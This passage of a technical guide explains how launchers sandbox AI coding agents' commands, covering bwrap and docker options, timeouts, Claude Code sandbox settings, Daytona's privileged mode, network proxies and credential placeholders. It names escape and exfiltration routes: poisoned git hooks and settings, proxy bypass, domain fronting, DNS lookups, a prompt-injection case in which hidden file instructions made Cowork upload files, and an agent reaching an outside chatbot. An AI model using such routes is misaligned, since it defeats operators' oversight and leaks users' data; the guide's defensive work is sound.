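  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
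  --proc /proc --dev /dev
  --ro-bind /home/dev/shop /work --bind /home/dev/results /out
  --remount-ro / --clearenv
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv TMPDIR /out --chdir /work
  -- python3 -m pytest -p no:cacheprovider --junitxml=/out/report.xml
```

The --unshare-all option also creates a new network namespace, so the tests have no network access. The tests already run as the developer, so the command needs no user option. Bwrap's root directory starts as a writable in-memory filesystem. Once the mounts are in place, --remount-ro makes it read-only, although /dev stays writable.

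The isolators differ most in where their programs come from. Docker and podman use the Python in the image, while bwrap uses the host's /usr. If the developer installed pytest in her home directory, the sandbox doesn't contain it. If the host has a newer Python than the image, a test can pass under bwrap and fail under docker. A launcher that switches between isolators should therefore report which one it used, even if every limit in the request stayed the same.

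### Running the command

The launcher should check that the isolator works before the first run, because an installed isolator can still fail. Running a trivial command in a small sandbox would reveal the Ubuntu restriction described earlier, which looking for a file called bwrap would miss. Codex runs such a test with new user and network namespaces. The launcher still has to handle later failures, because a daemon may stop after the check.

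The launcher also has to find the right program. *codex-linux-sandbox*, the description of Codex's Linux component, states that Codex uses the first bwrap on the system's search path that is outside the current working directory. Without that exclusion, a project could include its own program called bwrap, and Codex would run it with the developer's full rights.

The launcher then builds the argument list and starts the isolator directly, so no shell can misread the arguments. The isolator still interprets some of them, however. Docker's --mount separates its settings with commas, so a folder name that contains a comma can change the mount. The launcher has to quote such names correctly or reject them. Docker treats everything after the image name as part of the command, not as its own options. In the bwrap version, the double dash separates bwrap's options from the command.

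The launcher should connect the command's input to an empty source. Otherwise, a program that prompts for input will wait until the deadline. The launcher also has to read normal output and error messages at the same time. Each goes through its own pipe, which on Linux normally holds 64 KiB of unread output before the program writing to it has to wait. If the launcher reads only one pipe, a test suite that prints a lot can fill the other and hang.

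Docker normally keeps its own log of everything a container prints, so a command that prints in an endless loop can fill the host's disk even if the launcher discards everything past the first 1 MiB. The option `--log-driver none` turns this log off.

The launcher also needs a way to distinguish the isolator's failures from the command's, because both can produce the same exit status. Pytest returns 1 when a test fails, and bwrap returns 1 when it can't build the sandbox. A harness that checks only the exit status may report to the model that its code is broken when the tests never started. Docker reserves 125 for its own errors, but a program inside the container can also return 125. Bwrap can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the command's status through a separate channel.

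Status 137 means that something killed the process, either the kernel at the memory limit or the launcher at the deadline. The launcher should record whether its own timer expired. Docker records whether a container ran out of memory, but --rm deletes that record along with the container. A launcher that needs the record can leave out --rm, read the record and then delete the container, but if it crashes before deleting the container, the container remains.

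After the run, the launcher collects the report from the results folder. It should refuse symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The tests can write anything in that folder, including a link to a private file that they can't read themselves. If the launcher follows the link with the developer's permissions, it could send the private file to the model.

### Stopping a command that runs too long

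The timer should run outside the sandbox, where the tests can't interfere with it. Stopping the launcher's docker command at the 60-second limit often doesn't stop the tests, because that command is only a client of the daemon, and the container runs separately.

If the launcher sends the client SIGTERM, the usual request to end, the client forwards it to the container. But on Linux, according to Docker, a container's first process ignores SIGTERM unless it has code to handle the signal. In the example, that process is Python, which has no such code by default, so the tests continue. Docker's --init option makes a small program the first process instead. That program forwards SIGTERM to Python, which is now an ordinary process and ends by default.

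Forcibly killing the client doesn't stop the container either. Docker's manual page for the run command doesn't describe this case, but it follows from the design. No program can catch or forward a forced kill, and the container is a child of the daemon's processes, not of the client. The container runs until its command ends, and --rm removes it only then. A test in an endless loop would keep running after the launcher had reported a timeout.

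The launcher therefore has to address the container by name. `docker stop call-42` sends a request to stop and waits ten seconds by default before killing the container, so a test that ignores a request sent at 60 seconds could run for about 70. `docker rm --force call-42` kills and removes the container immediately. To give the tests time to save a report, the launcher can send the stop request at 50 seconds and the forced kill at 60.

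If the launcher chooses the container's name in advance, it can find the container even if it never receives an identifier. The remaining race occurs when the deadline passes while the daemon is still creating the container. The removal may then find nothing, and the container may start a moment later. Creating and starting the container with separate commands prevents this race, because no test runs until the launcher has confirmed that the container exists.

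The three isolators differ most when the launcher crashes and its timer stops. Docker lets the tests run until they finish, however long that takes. Podman also keeps the container running after its client dies, but its monitor process still enforces the 60-second limit. Bwrap's `--die-with-parent` option makes the kernel kill the sandbox as soon as the launcher dies. The kernel also kills everything the tests started, because bwrap created a process namespace.

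If the launcher has several threads, the bwrap option can kill the tests while the launcher is still running. Linux counts the thread that started bwrap as its parent, so the kernel kills the tests when that thread ends. With docker, the launcher can label each container and remove leftovers with that label the next time it starts. Code inside the container can't see these labels, so the agent can't learn anything about the launcher from them.

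### One sandbox per call or one per session

A launcher can create a new sandbox for each tool call, or create one for a whole session and send each command into it. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, a new Docker container takes 0.25 seconds to start, and sending a command to a running container takes 0.1 seconds. New containers would then add 50 seconds in total, and a single session container would add about 20. The 0.25-second figure is close to Wang and Zheng's measurement, mentioned earlier, and the 0.1-second figure is an assumption.

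| Arrangement | Calculation | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| New docker container per call | 200 × 0.25 s | 50 s |
| One docker container per session | 0.25 s + 200 × 0.1 s | about 20 s |
| New bwrap sandbox per call | 200 × 0.05 s | 10 s |

The bwrap row uses a start-up time of about 50 milliseconds, taken from the documentation for bnerd, a command-line tool with an AI mode. If the model needs five seconds for each reply, the 200 replies take 1,000 seconds, and even the slowest arrangement adds only 5%. Setup inside the sandbox can take far longer. If installing the project's libraries took 20 seconds in each new container, it would add more than an hour over 200 calls, which is a reason to put the libraries in the image.

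Running each call in its own sandbox prevents one command from affecting the next, except through files in writable folders. If calls share a sandbox for the whole session, a malicious package installed in one call can replace pytest and make tests in later calls pass regardless of what the code does. Background processes also accumulate and share one memory limit. But many tasks need state to persist between calls. For example, an agent may start a web server in one call and send it a request in the next, which is impossible if the sandbox is removed in between.

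A session also divides the launcher's request between creating the sandbox and running each command. The command that runs a program in an existing Docker container can set the program's user, environment and working directory, but not the container's mounts, network or memory limit. The launcher has to choose those before it knows what the agent will run, so they tend to allow as much as the most demanding command needs. NeMo Gym's interface similarly puts the image, memory and disk space in the sandbox's specification and the 60-second limit in the individual call.

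Deadlines are harder to enforce in a session because the launcher has to stop one command without destroying the session. Inspect uses a timer inside the container and a longer timeout on the host. Code that runs as the same user as the inner timer may be able to stop it, and then the launcher can reliably end the command only by killing the whole container, which loses the session.

Inspect also reports to its caller which timer expired. AISI defines the reason "command" for a program that ran too long and "no_response" for a sandbox that didn't answer, in which case the command may still be running. The difference affects scoring because the model is responsible for a slow program but not for a stalled daemon. It also matters for retries. Inspect allows up to two, each of at most 60 seconds, so a 60-second command could occupy 180 seconds and run three times. Repeating a command is harmless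 in most tests, but not if it charges a customer. The caller can turn retries off.

Inspect creates one sandbox for each test problem. This suits most agent work because commands for one task can build on one another, and the next task starts in a clean sandbox. The final test run should still have a new sandbox, because its result determines whether someone accepts the agent's work, and earlier commands may have changed the tools that produce that result.

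### Five launcher interfaces

The interfaces of MCPShell, bnerd, Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, Codex's Linux sandbox and Inspect each divide these choices differently. MCPShell is an open-source program that offers shell commands to models as tools. pkg.go.dev's *runner* (2026) documents the part of MCPShell that executes those commands, but it covers a February version that newer ones have replaced.

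| Interface | What runs in the sandbox | Who chooses the isolator | How long the sandbox lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPShell | One command | The caller, from four types | One command |
| bnerd | The whole tool, including its AI mode | The tool, in a fixed order | Until the tool exits |
| sandbox-runtime | Any program, including a whole agent | The operating system determines it | Until the program exits |
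| Codex on Linux | Each command | Codex, which looks for bwrap | One command |
| Inspect | Commands that tools send to it | The evaluation's author | One test problem |

Wrapping a whole agent confines more of its parts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but its file tools and the helper programs that users connect to it run outside. Starting Claude Code through sandbox-runtime puts all of them inside, but every command then gets the permissions the agent itself needs. Anthropic tells users to allow connections to the model's servers and write access to Claude Code's own settings. The tests in the example would therefore need a second sandbox inside the first to run with no network and only one writable folder. Anthropic also warns that a session that can change those settings can plant commands that run outside the sandbox at the next launch, so users should block writes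 to the sensitive files.

The two designs work well together. The outer sandbox limits the agent and its helpers, and a stricter inner sandbox limits each command. The outer sandbox must allow the inner one to start.

Bnerd looks for bwrap, then podman, then docker, and uses the first it finds. The user can change which one it picks only by installing or removing them. The choice affects which programs are available as well as speed, because bwrap uses the host's programs while podman and docker use an image that bnerd builds. The command "bnerd isolate doctor" shows which isolator bnerd would select and which folders it would mount. Normal mode mounts the user's credentials for Kubernetes (a system that manages containers on many machines), but strict mode doesn't.

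OpenAI's Codex offers its user a few named modes. In the default mode, the agent can read files, change those in its workspace and run routine commands. The user can make more folders writable. A named mode is easier to choose correctly than eleven separate fields, but it describes the needs of a typical session. A harness needs a more detailed request to give one test run 512 MiB and a single output folder.

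MCPShell comes closest to a general request, though it takes the command as a line of text and names the shell that should interpret it. It also substitutes parameters into that text, so the developer must ensure that a value from the model can't act as shell syntax. Inspect's argument list avoids this problem unless the tool's author chooses to call a shell.

MCPShell's options also differ between isolators. Firejail, another Linux sandboxing program, takes separate lists of readable and writable folders, while the docker type takes pairs of host and container paths. A caller that switches isolators has to rewrite the request, and could mistakenly make a folder writable when the operator intended it to be read-only. The docker type also has two overlapping network settings. One allows or forbids networking and the other names a network, but the documentation doesn't state which applies if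 they conflict. A single network field, with "none" as one of its values, would prevent this conflict.

MCPShell returns the output as text and an error if the command fails. Inspect returns normal output, error messages and the exit status separately, so a harness can tell a failed test from a sandbox that timed out. Neither result records what isolation was applied. This omission matters most for these two tools because MCPShell's "exec" type and Inspect's "local" type accept the same calls as the sandboxed types but run the command directly on the host.

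## When does a launcher deliver less isolation than its caller expects?

A launcher can return a command's correct output even if it ran the command with fewer restrictions than the caller requested, or with none. This usually happens without an attack, because a package is missing, a default favours convenience, or a product doesn't pass an option on to its isolator. A launcher fails open if it runs the command anyway when the requested isolation is unavailable, and fails closed if it refuses. Failing open lets the developer keep working, but she may not notice that the isolation is missing.

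### Claude Code's defaults

Claude Code's Bash sandbox is off until the user turns it on with the /sandbox command or the sandbox.enabled setting. According to Anthropic, it works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows), but on Windows itself Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. The sandbox may be off by default because some tools fail in it. Docker doesn't work, the test runner jest can hang, and on macOS some command-line tools can't verify encrypted connections. If the sandbox were on by default, new users would meet these failures before they knew it existed.

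When enabled, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start. The tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow Claude Code's permission rules instead. If a user blocks a folder with the sandbox's denyRead setting, the Read tool can still open files in it. A permission rule that denies the Read tool access to the folder is safer, because Claude Code also adds such rules to the sandbox's configuration.

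Local MCP servers (separate programs that supply tools to the agent) and hooks (commands the user sets to run at certain points in a session) also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Many need that access, for example to log in to a database. Running all of Claude Code in an outer sandbox, as described earlier, confines them too.

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bwrap and socat, which relays the sandbox's network traffic. If either is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, so a developer can start work on a new machine before installing both. If failIfUnavailable is set to true, Claude Code exits at start-up instead. A company that applies this setting to every computer also stops Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where the sandbox doesn't exist.

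The sandbox can still start without a third component, an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. If the filter is missing on WSL2, sandboxed commands may be able to launch Windows programs, because WSL passes launch requests over a Unix socket. The /sandbox panel shows whether the filter is installed.

A command that fails in the sandbox may also be retried outside it. Anthropic calls this an escape hatch for tools that don't work in the sandbox. In Manual mode the user has to approve the retry, in auto mode a classifier decides, and in the mode that skips permission prompts it runs without review. An existing permission rule can also approve it, so a user who allowed all curl commands to avoid repeated prompts has also allowed them to run unsandboxed. Setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false turns the retry off.

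An operator who relies on the sandbox needs both settings because they cover different failures. If bwrap is missing, failIfUnavailable stops Claude Code from starting. If bwrap is installed but can't start, as sometimes happens inside a container, each command fails separately, and the retry could then run it unsandboxed. This configuration closes both routes:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
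    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Commands that match the excludedCommands setting still run outside the sandbox. Developers need this setting for tools such as Docker, but a pattern like "docker *" exempts every Docker command. A pattern that names a script in the project is also risky, because the agent can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access.

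A downloaded project can contain its own Claude Code settings. Before version 2.1.285, those settings could turn the retry back on after the user had turned it off in her own settings. They no longer can, but they can still loosen the sandbox in other ways, such as by excluding more commands. Claude Code ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox if an administrator turns the retry off in centrally managed settings, or if the user turns it off with the --settings option at start-up.

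### Daytona's privileged mode

Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced several of Daytona's weak results to one line in its runner, the program that creates its containers. The line starts every sandbox in Docker's privileged mode, and no setting overrides it.

They checked whether an operator could apply seven hardening layers to each product: a seccomp filter, AppArmor, SELinux, a user namespace, reduced capabilities, the no_new_privs flag and a process limit. Daytona's runner prevented five of them, although runc supports all seven. Privileged mode ruled out the seccomp filter, AppArmor, the user namespace and the no_new_privs flag, and the runner has no field for a process limit. An operator who wanted any of the five had to change Daytona's source code.

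Privileged mode is often turned on for convenience. JetBrains' *Sysbox Configuration* explains that running Docker inside a container requires access to the host's devices and files, which privileged mode grants along with root access to the host. Daytona supports Docker inside its sandboxes, which is probably why its runner uses privileged mode.

Daytona's hosted service has a safeguard that the tested installation lacked. According to Daytona's *Security Exhibit*, the service uses Sysbox, a modified version of runc that places every sandbox in a user namespace with its own range of unprivileged host users. Docker Desktop can use Sysbox too, and Docker's *How does it work?* claims that this lets even privileged containers run securely. The same line in Daytona's runner would therefore do much less harm under Sysbox than under plain runc.

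Daytona's hosted service already used Sysbox before the comparison appeared. In a notice about an April 2026 kernel flaw, Daytona wrote that nobody had breached the Sysbox boundary. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested a self-hosted installation with runc, so their finding and Daytona's claims about its service can both be true.

It is less clear whether the self-hosted runner has changed. Daytona's *Isolation*, part of its current documentation, says that code in a container sandbox runs as root "without affecting the runner", but doesn't mention privileged mode. An operator can check her own installation by running this command against the Docker daemon that creates the sandboxes:

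```
docker inspect --format \
  '{{.HostConfig.Privileged}} {{.HostConfig.Runtime}}' NAME
```

The answer "true runc" means that the sandbox still has the configuration that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found.

Sysbox doesn't give a sandbox its own kernel. The April flaw could in theory have let one sandbox corrupt cached files that other customers' sandboxes could read. Daytona says it fixed all its machines within 12 hours and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. It now also offers full virtual machines as sandboxes, which are a better choice for hostile code.

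### Hardening layers in the other four products

Together, the other four products prevented only one layer. The table leaves out SELinux, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't test because their host used AppArmor.

| Product | Active by default | Operator can add | Needs a source change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Seccomp, reduced capabilities, no_new_privs, process limit | User namespace | AppArmor |
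| E2B | Seccomp, no_new_privs | The other 4 | None |
| Arrakis | Seccomp | The other 5 | None |
| microsandbox | None | All 6 | None |
| Daytona | Reduced capabilities | None | The other 5 |

The number of active layers is a misleading measure of isolation across these products, because the layers are a container's only isolation but an extra barrier around a microVM. In gVisor, they are part of the main barrier between the Sentry and the host. Ranking the products by active layers would put Daytona's container ahead of microsandbox's microVM, even though the microVM has its own kernel.

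Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore compare the products only by the last column, which shows how many layers the operator cannot add to each one. That comparison is fair, but it measures which layers are available, so Microsandbox gets the best possible result even though it runs with none of them until someone adds them.

gVisor's process limit of 76,946 counts as active only because Andronchik and Lokhmakov accepted any finite number. Daytona's single active layer may not apply to the agent's code, because they measured the container's first process, and privileged mode would give the capabilities back to programs that run after it. They inferred from source code what an operator can add, but did not test it. They are least sure that a VMM would still work in a user namespace, because it could lose access to KVM.

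gVisor's missing layer is easy to overlook because nothing reports an error. If an operator asks Docker to apply an AppArmor profile to a gVisor container, Docker passes the request on and gVisor silently discards it. A launcher that copies the requested options into its report would then claim a protection that doesn't exist. It should report what it can observe on the running process.

### Common causes and how to prevent them

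The same request can run under different isolators. Agenta, a platform for running agents, lets operators of self-hosted installations choose between Daytona and local runs. Agenta's *Sandbox isolation and security* warns that local runs don't isolate agents from each other or from the program that runs them. Each request should therefore list the acceptable isolators, and if the launcher reports a different one, the harness should treat that as an error.

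Even the right isolator may not support separate limits for each command. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a design guide for agent software, examined release 0.0.65 of Anthropic's sandbox-runtime. A program that uses it as a library can give each command its own file rules, but all commands share one network policy, so simultaneous commands can't have different network limits. Grida recommends a separate managing process for each set of permissions.

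Operators sometimes mount the Docker daemon's socket, usually /var/run/docker.sock, in a sandbox so that an agent can build images. This gives the agent the daemon's privileges on the host, usually root. The launcher should reject any mount that contains the socket, including a mount of all of /var/run. An agent that needs Docker can have its own daemon inside a virtual machine.

**Inherited environment variables.** Claude Code removes an environment variable from sandboxed commands only if someone has listed it, because it has no built-in list of credentials. Credential files need the same care, since sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default. A launcher that starts with an empty environment is safer because forgetting to add a needed variable makes a command fail visibly, while forgetting to list a secret leaks it without any error. Running `compgen -e` in bash inside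 a sandbox prints the names of its environment variables without their values.

A sandboxed command can get code to run outside the sandbox by changing a file that a trusted program runs later. Git, for example, can automatically run scripts called hooks at each commit, so if the command changes one of these hooks, the developer's next commit runs the new script outside the sandbox. Shell start-up files and editor settings carry the same risk. Claude Code blocks writes to all of these files, and to its own settings, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write. The user can lift the block only by turning off file isolation entirely. According to Grida, developers who build their own sandboxes routinely forget such files.

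A list of protected files can't include everything that someone will run later, because a coding agent's job includes editing build scripts and tests. The developer should run those in a sandbox too, at least until she has reviewed the changes.

In an unprivileged container, bwrap can't mount a new /proc, the directory through which the kernel shows information about processes. Claude Code's enableWeakerNestedSandbox setting avoids the resulting error by reusing the container's /proc, which lets sandboxed commands see information about other processes. Anthropic says that this considerably weakens the sandbox and recommends it only where the outer container already provides the necessary isolation. A developer who turns it on just to remove the error may not know that it weakens the sandbox. The launcher should include the setting in its report, and the operator should restrict the outer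 container as if bwrap weren't there.

**A folder can be replaced after the launcher checks it.** A launcher may check that a path leads to the project and then pass the path to the isolator. If another process replaces the folder with a link in the meantime, the isolator mounts the folder the link points to. The launcher can prevent this by opening the folder once, then checking and mounting that open folder. If the isolator accepts only a path, no untrusted process should be able to change the folders along it during setup.

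The gap can also last for days. For example, a user may approve a script by name, and the agent may edit it before the next run. Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found the same fault in permissions, files and tool descriptions, which software "checked once and trusted forever". In one of those papers, which tested 66 tasks, a combination of rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tool calls reduced the share of runs with such a gap from 12% to 8%. Because most of the problem remained, a launcher should tie each approval to the file's exact content, for example with a hash, and check it again immediately before the run.

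A launcher's own code can also contain flaws. Rashidi confirmed two in Claude Code, both since fixed, that could take effect before the user had decided whether to trust a project.

### Testing a launcher

A few harmless commands can show whether the restrictions are in place. The test below uses the request from the previous section, with a read-only project at /work, a writable folder at /out, no network and 512 MiB of memory. The reader first creates a file called sandbox-canary in her home directory, containing any text, then sends each command through the launcher as an ordinary tool call.

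```
cat /home/dev/sandbox-canary
touch /home/dev/sandbox-probe
touch /work/sandbox-probe
touch /out/sandbox-probe
python3 -c "import socket; socket.create_connection(('example.com', 443), 5)"
id -u
grep -E 'CapEff|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp:' /proc/self/status
cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max
```

| Probe | Expected result with docker or podman |
|---|---|
| Read the file in the home directory | Error |
| Write to the home directory | Error |
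| Write to /work | Error |
| Write to /out | Success |
| Connect to example.com | Error |
| User number | 1000 |
| CapEff (capabilities) | Only zeros |
| NoNewPrivs | 1 |
| Seccomp | 2, which means that a filter is active |
| Memory limit | 536870912 bytes, which is 512 MiB |

The bwrap version should give the same results except for the last two. Its Seccomp value is 0 because the request supplies no filter. The memory file doesn't exist inside the sandbox, so the reader has to check the memory limit from the host. Commands such as `free` are a poor substitute for that file. Daytona notes that in its sandboxes these commands show the host's values instead of the sandbox's limits.

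The reader should also run the first and fifth commands outside the sandbox, where both should succeed. If the connection fails there too, the machine may be offline, so the error inside the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox blocked the connection. The write to /out is a similar check, because without it a sandbox in which every command fails would appear to pass.

If the user ID is 0, /proc/self/uid_map shows which outside user the sandbox's root user maps to. In an ordinary Docker container, a line that begins with two zeros means that root inside is also root on the host. Under Sysbox the second number should be nonzero, so Daytona's customers can check its claim themselves. In a microVM, this file and the status values describe the guest kernel, not how the host confines the VMM.

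Anthropic suggests testing Claude Code's sandbox by asking the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe` and declining any offer to retry outside the sandbox. The write should fail unless the user has made her home directory writable. The user can't test the sandbox by typing the command at Claude Code's own shell prompt, because commands entered there usually run outside it. Reading the canary file succeeds by default, so that test is useful only after the user has blocked reads of her home directory.

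The last test checks what the launcher does when its isolator is unavailable. On a machine with no important data, the reader can stop the Docker daemon or move `bwrap` out of the search path, then have the launcher run `echo launcher-ran`. If the command prints `launcher-ran`, the launcher ran it on the host or in a different sandbox. Claude Code should exit at start-up if `failIfUnavailable` is set.

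Some launchers check for the isolator only once, so this test is worth repeating with the isolator removed between two calls. It is also worth repeating after each update, because Claude Code's rules for the retry have changed between versions. A launcher that fails closed returns an error naming the missing isolator.

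## How are network access and credentials controlled?

If the operator gives a sandbox both a private file and network access, a command can send the file out without attacking the kernel. Even a virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because reading the file and connecting to a server are both permitted. To prevent the leak, the operator has to keep the file out of the sandbox or control outbound traffic.

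Withholding files from a coding agent offers limited protection, because the agent needs the project folder, which often contains secrets. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents warns that even a read-only mount can expose passwords in .env files, package-registry tokens and private keys, and advises removing them before mounting the folder. The source code may also be confidential, but the agent can't work without it.

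### No network, an address filter or a proxy

Giving the sandbox no network access is the simplest and strongest control. It suits a test run whose libraries are already in the image. But commands in the sandbox can't install packages or call web services, and an agent that runs entirely inside it can't reach its model.

A firewall on the host can instead compare each packet's destination address and port with a list. This works for every program and protocol, and code in the sandbox can't turn it off. However, people want to allow sites by name, and the firewall has to match them by IP address. A large site may use many addresses and change them often, so the list tends to break. One address may also serve thousands of unrelated sites, so allowing one site tends to allow the others. The operator also needs a rule for name lookups, because a lookup sends the requested name to outside servers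 and the name can contain data. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI of an agent that reached an outside chatbot by a path its network filter did not cover.

A proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. A command in the sandbox gives the proxy the name of the server to connect to, so the operator can control access with a list of domains such as pypi.org.

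| | No network | Address filter on the host | Proxy with a domain list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | None needed | Destination address and port | Requested name and port |
| Programs that work | Those that need no server | Any | Those that can use a proxy |
| Main gap | Sockets the operator mounts | Other sites at an allowed address | The contents of the request |

An address filter works best with a proxy. For cloud servers, Anthropic suggests a private network that has no internet gateway, with firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. The filter then needs to allow only one address, which the operator controls.

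### One request through a proxy

Suppose an agent runs "pip install requests" in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, and the user has allowed pypi.org. Claude Code starts the command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. It also sets the HTTPS_PROXY environment variable to an address inside the sandbox. Pip reads the variable, connects to that address and sends this line:

```
CONNECT pypi.org:443 HTTP/1.1
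```

This is a request for a tunnel to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A relay in the sandbox passes the request through a Unix socket to the proxy, which runs on the user's machine outside the sandbox.

The proxy compares the name with its lists of denied and allowed domains. Because pypi.org is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its address. According to Anthropic, the proxy then refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. Without this check, an allowed name could lead to a private service on the user's machine, or to the internal address where cloud servers collect their credentials. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to.

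The proxy then connects to PyPI and copies data in both directions. Pip sets up encryption with PyPI through the tunnel, so the proxy can't read the data they exchange after that. The index directs pip to files.pythonhosted.org for the package, and pip requests another tunnel. That name isn't on the list, so Claude Code asks the user.

The mode determines what happens when a command tries to reach an unlisted host. In auto mode, the agent has to list the hosts that a command needs, a classifier reviews them together with the command, and an approval lasts only until that command ends. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through. The strictAllowlist setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode, so anyone who relies on the domain list during an unattended run should turn it on.

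Tracekit Box, the microVM sandbox described earlier, handles two of these steps more strictly. It doesn't look up an unlisted name until a person on the host has approved the connection, because the lookup itself could carry data. It also refuses private network addresses even when the name is on the list, whereas Claude Code's proxy connects to allowed servers on a company's internal network. Tracekit Box's rule is safer for code from strangers, which has no reason to reach an internal network, but a team with its own package server needs Claude Code's rule.

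### Making the proxy compulsory

HTTPS_PROXY is only a convention. Pip, curl, npm and git follow it, but Node.js's fetch function ignores it by default, and a malicious program can ignore it too. If the sandbox also has an ordinary network connection, such programs connect directly and bypass the domain list.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of Coder, which sells development environments, describes the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. This draft standard from March 2026 rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. Proxy variables score 1 because the code can bypass them. Namespaces and other limits that the kernel enforces score 3. A sandbox scores 4 if the resource doesn't exist inside it, for example when it has no network device.

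To make the proxy compulsory, the operator removes every other route. Anthropic's example for Docker combines "--network none" with a mounted Unix socket that leads to a proxy on the host. A launcher could add these options to the docker request shown earlier:

```
--network none
--mount type=bind,src=/run/egress/proxy.sock,dst=/run/proxy.sock
--env HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:3128
```

Most programs expect a proxy at a network address, not at a socket file. The image therefore needs a relay, which has to start before the command:

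```
socat TCP-LISTEN:3128,bind=127.0.0.1,fork UNIX-CONNECT:/run/proxy.sock
```

The operator doesn't have to trust this relay, because code that kills the relay loses its connection, and code that bypasses it still reaches the same proxy and list. In a microVM, a vsock channel can replace the mounted socket.

A program that ignores the proxy now fails to connect instead of bypassing the allowlist. In Claude Code's sandbox, this affects plain ssh, most database drivers and anything that uses UDP, even when the host is on the list. Anthropic's suggested fix for a database client is to exclude the script that uses it from the sandbox, which gives the script the user's full access to files and the network. A tool outside the sandbox that runs only the necessary query would expose much less, but someone would have to write it.

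Two commands show whether a proxy is compulsory, provided that pypi.org is on the list:

```
curl -I https://pypi.org/
curl -I --noproxy '*' https://pypi.org/
```

The command without "--noproxy" should succeed, and the one with it should fail because it tries to connect directly. If both succeed, commands can bypass the proxy.

An operator can replace Claude Code's proxy to log or inspect traffic, but the replacement then has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic that goes through it.

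### What a domain list cannot see

Encryption hides the tunnel's contents from the proxy. The proxy records a connection to github.com, but it can't distinguish downloading a library from uploading the project to a stranger's repository. Claude Code's built-in proxy still works this way by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation. An experimental setting, network.tlsTerminate, makes the proxy decrypt traffic so that it can insert credentials, but Anthropic notes that the setting doesn't add content filtering. To inspect the contents, the operator has to supply a separate proxy and install its certificate in the sandbox.

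The requested name can also be misleading, because the sandboxed program supplies it. Some large hosting networks choose the destination from another name inside the encrypted data, so a program can ask for an allowed site and reach a different one on the same network, a technique called domain fronting. Tracekit Box refuses the connection if the requested name differs from the one the program sends unencrypted while setting up encryption. Detecting a different name inside the encrypted data requires the proxy to decrypt the connection.

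Some allowed servers also fetch content from other servers for their callers. Ghosh gives the example of the Go programming language's public module proxy, which could relay data from the workspace to another server.

Anthropic's list of approved domains for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, let data out through an Anthropic address. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and needs access to api.anthropic.com to function. Someone outside Anthropic reported to the company that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to another person's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as intended, and so did the list, because the files went to an approved address.

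Anthropic now calls an allowed domain a "capability grant", since it gives the sandbox access to every function the server offers. The company fixed the leak with another proxy, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's session token. The proxy therefore rejects uploads to another account, which need that account's key. It runs inside the virtual machine because, according to Anthropic, a request's origin can be determined only there. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine could probably tamper with the proxy.

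A short domain allowlist still blocks almost every server an attacker might own, so the case is a reason to choose domains carefully rather than abandon allowlists. The riskiest entries are services where anyone can open an account and store data, including many of the sites developers use most.

### Replacing credentials with placeholders

A domain allowlist can't protect a key that the sandbox holds, because a command can send the key to any allowed service that stores text. Credential brokering keeps the key on the host. The sandbox holds a placeholder, and the proxy puts the real key into approved requests.

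Suppose an agent needs a GitHub token to open a pull request. In Tracekit Box, the operator binds the token to api.github.com and to the one web request header that carries login details. The environment variable in the sandbox contains "tkbox_GH_" followed by 32 random-looking characters. GitHub's command-line tool puts this placeholder in the header as if it were a token. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the host and header, substitutes the real token, and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.

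Decryption works only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate in place of GitHub's. The sandbox must therefore trust the proxy's certificate authority, which could impersonate any site. Tracekit Box creates a separate authority for each sandbox and restricts it to the hosts with bound secrets.

Claude Code has a similar feature called masking. Its injectHosts setting lists the hosts that may receive the real key. If the user omits this setting, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to every allowed domain, so a command could leak the key by sending the placeholder to the wrong service. Forgetting to enable decryption is less dangerous, because the server then receives only the placeholder and the login fails.

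To mask part of a file, the user supplies a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable. The user can check the masking by asking the agent to print the file, which should show a placeholder on Linux. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the whole file instead.

Simple substitution doesn't work for every service. A program that calls Amazon's cloud uses its secret key to sign the request and sends the signature instead of the key, so signing with a placeholder produces an invalid signature. Claude Code's proxy recognises ordinary signed requests and re-signs them with the real key, but it can't re-sign some types, such as streaming uploads.

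Operators can also avoid decryption. Claude Code can send its model requests unencrypted to a local proxy, which adds the key and encrypts the requests before forwarding them. For other services, a tool outside the sandbox can hold the key and make the request.

### Docker Sandboxes and Tracekit Box

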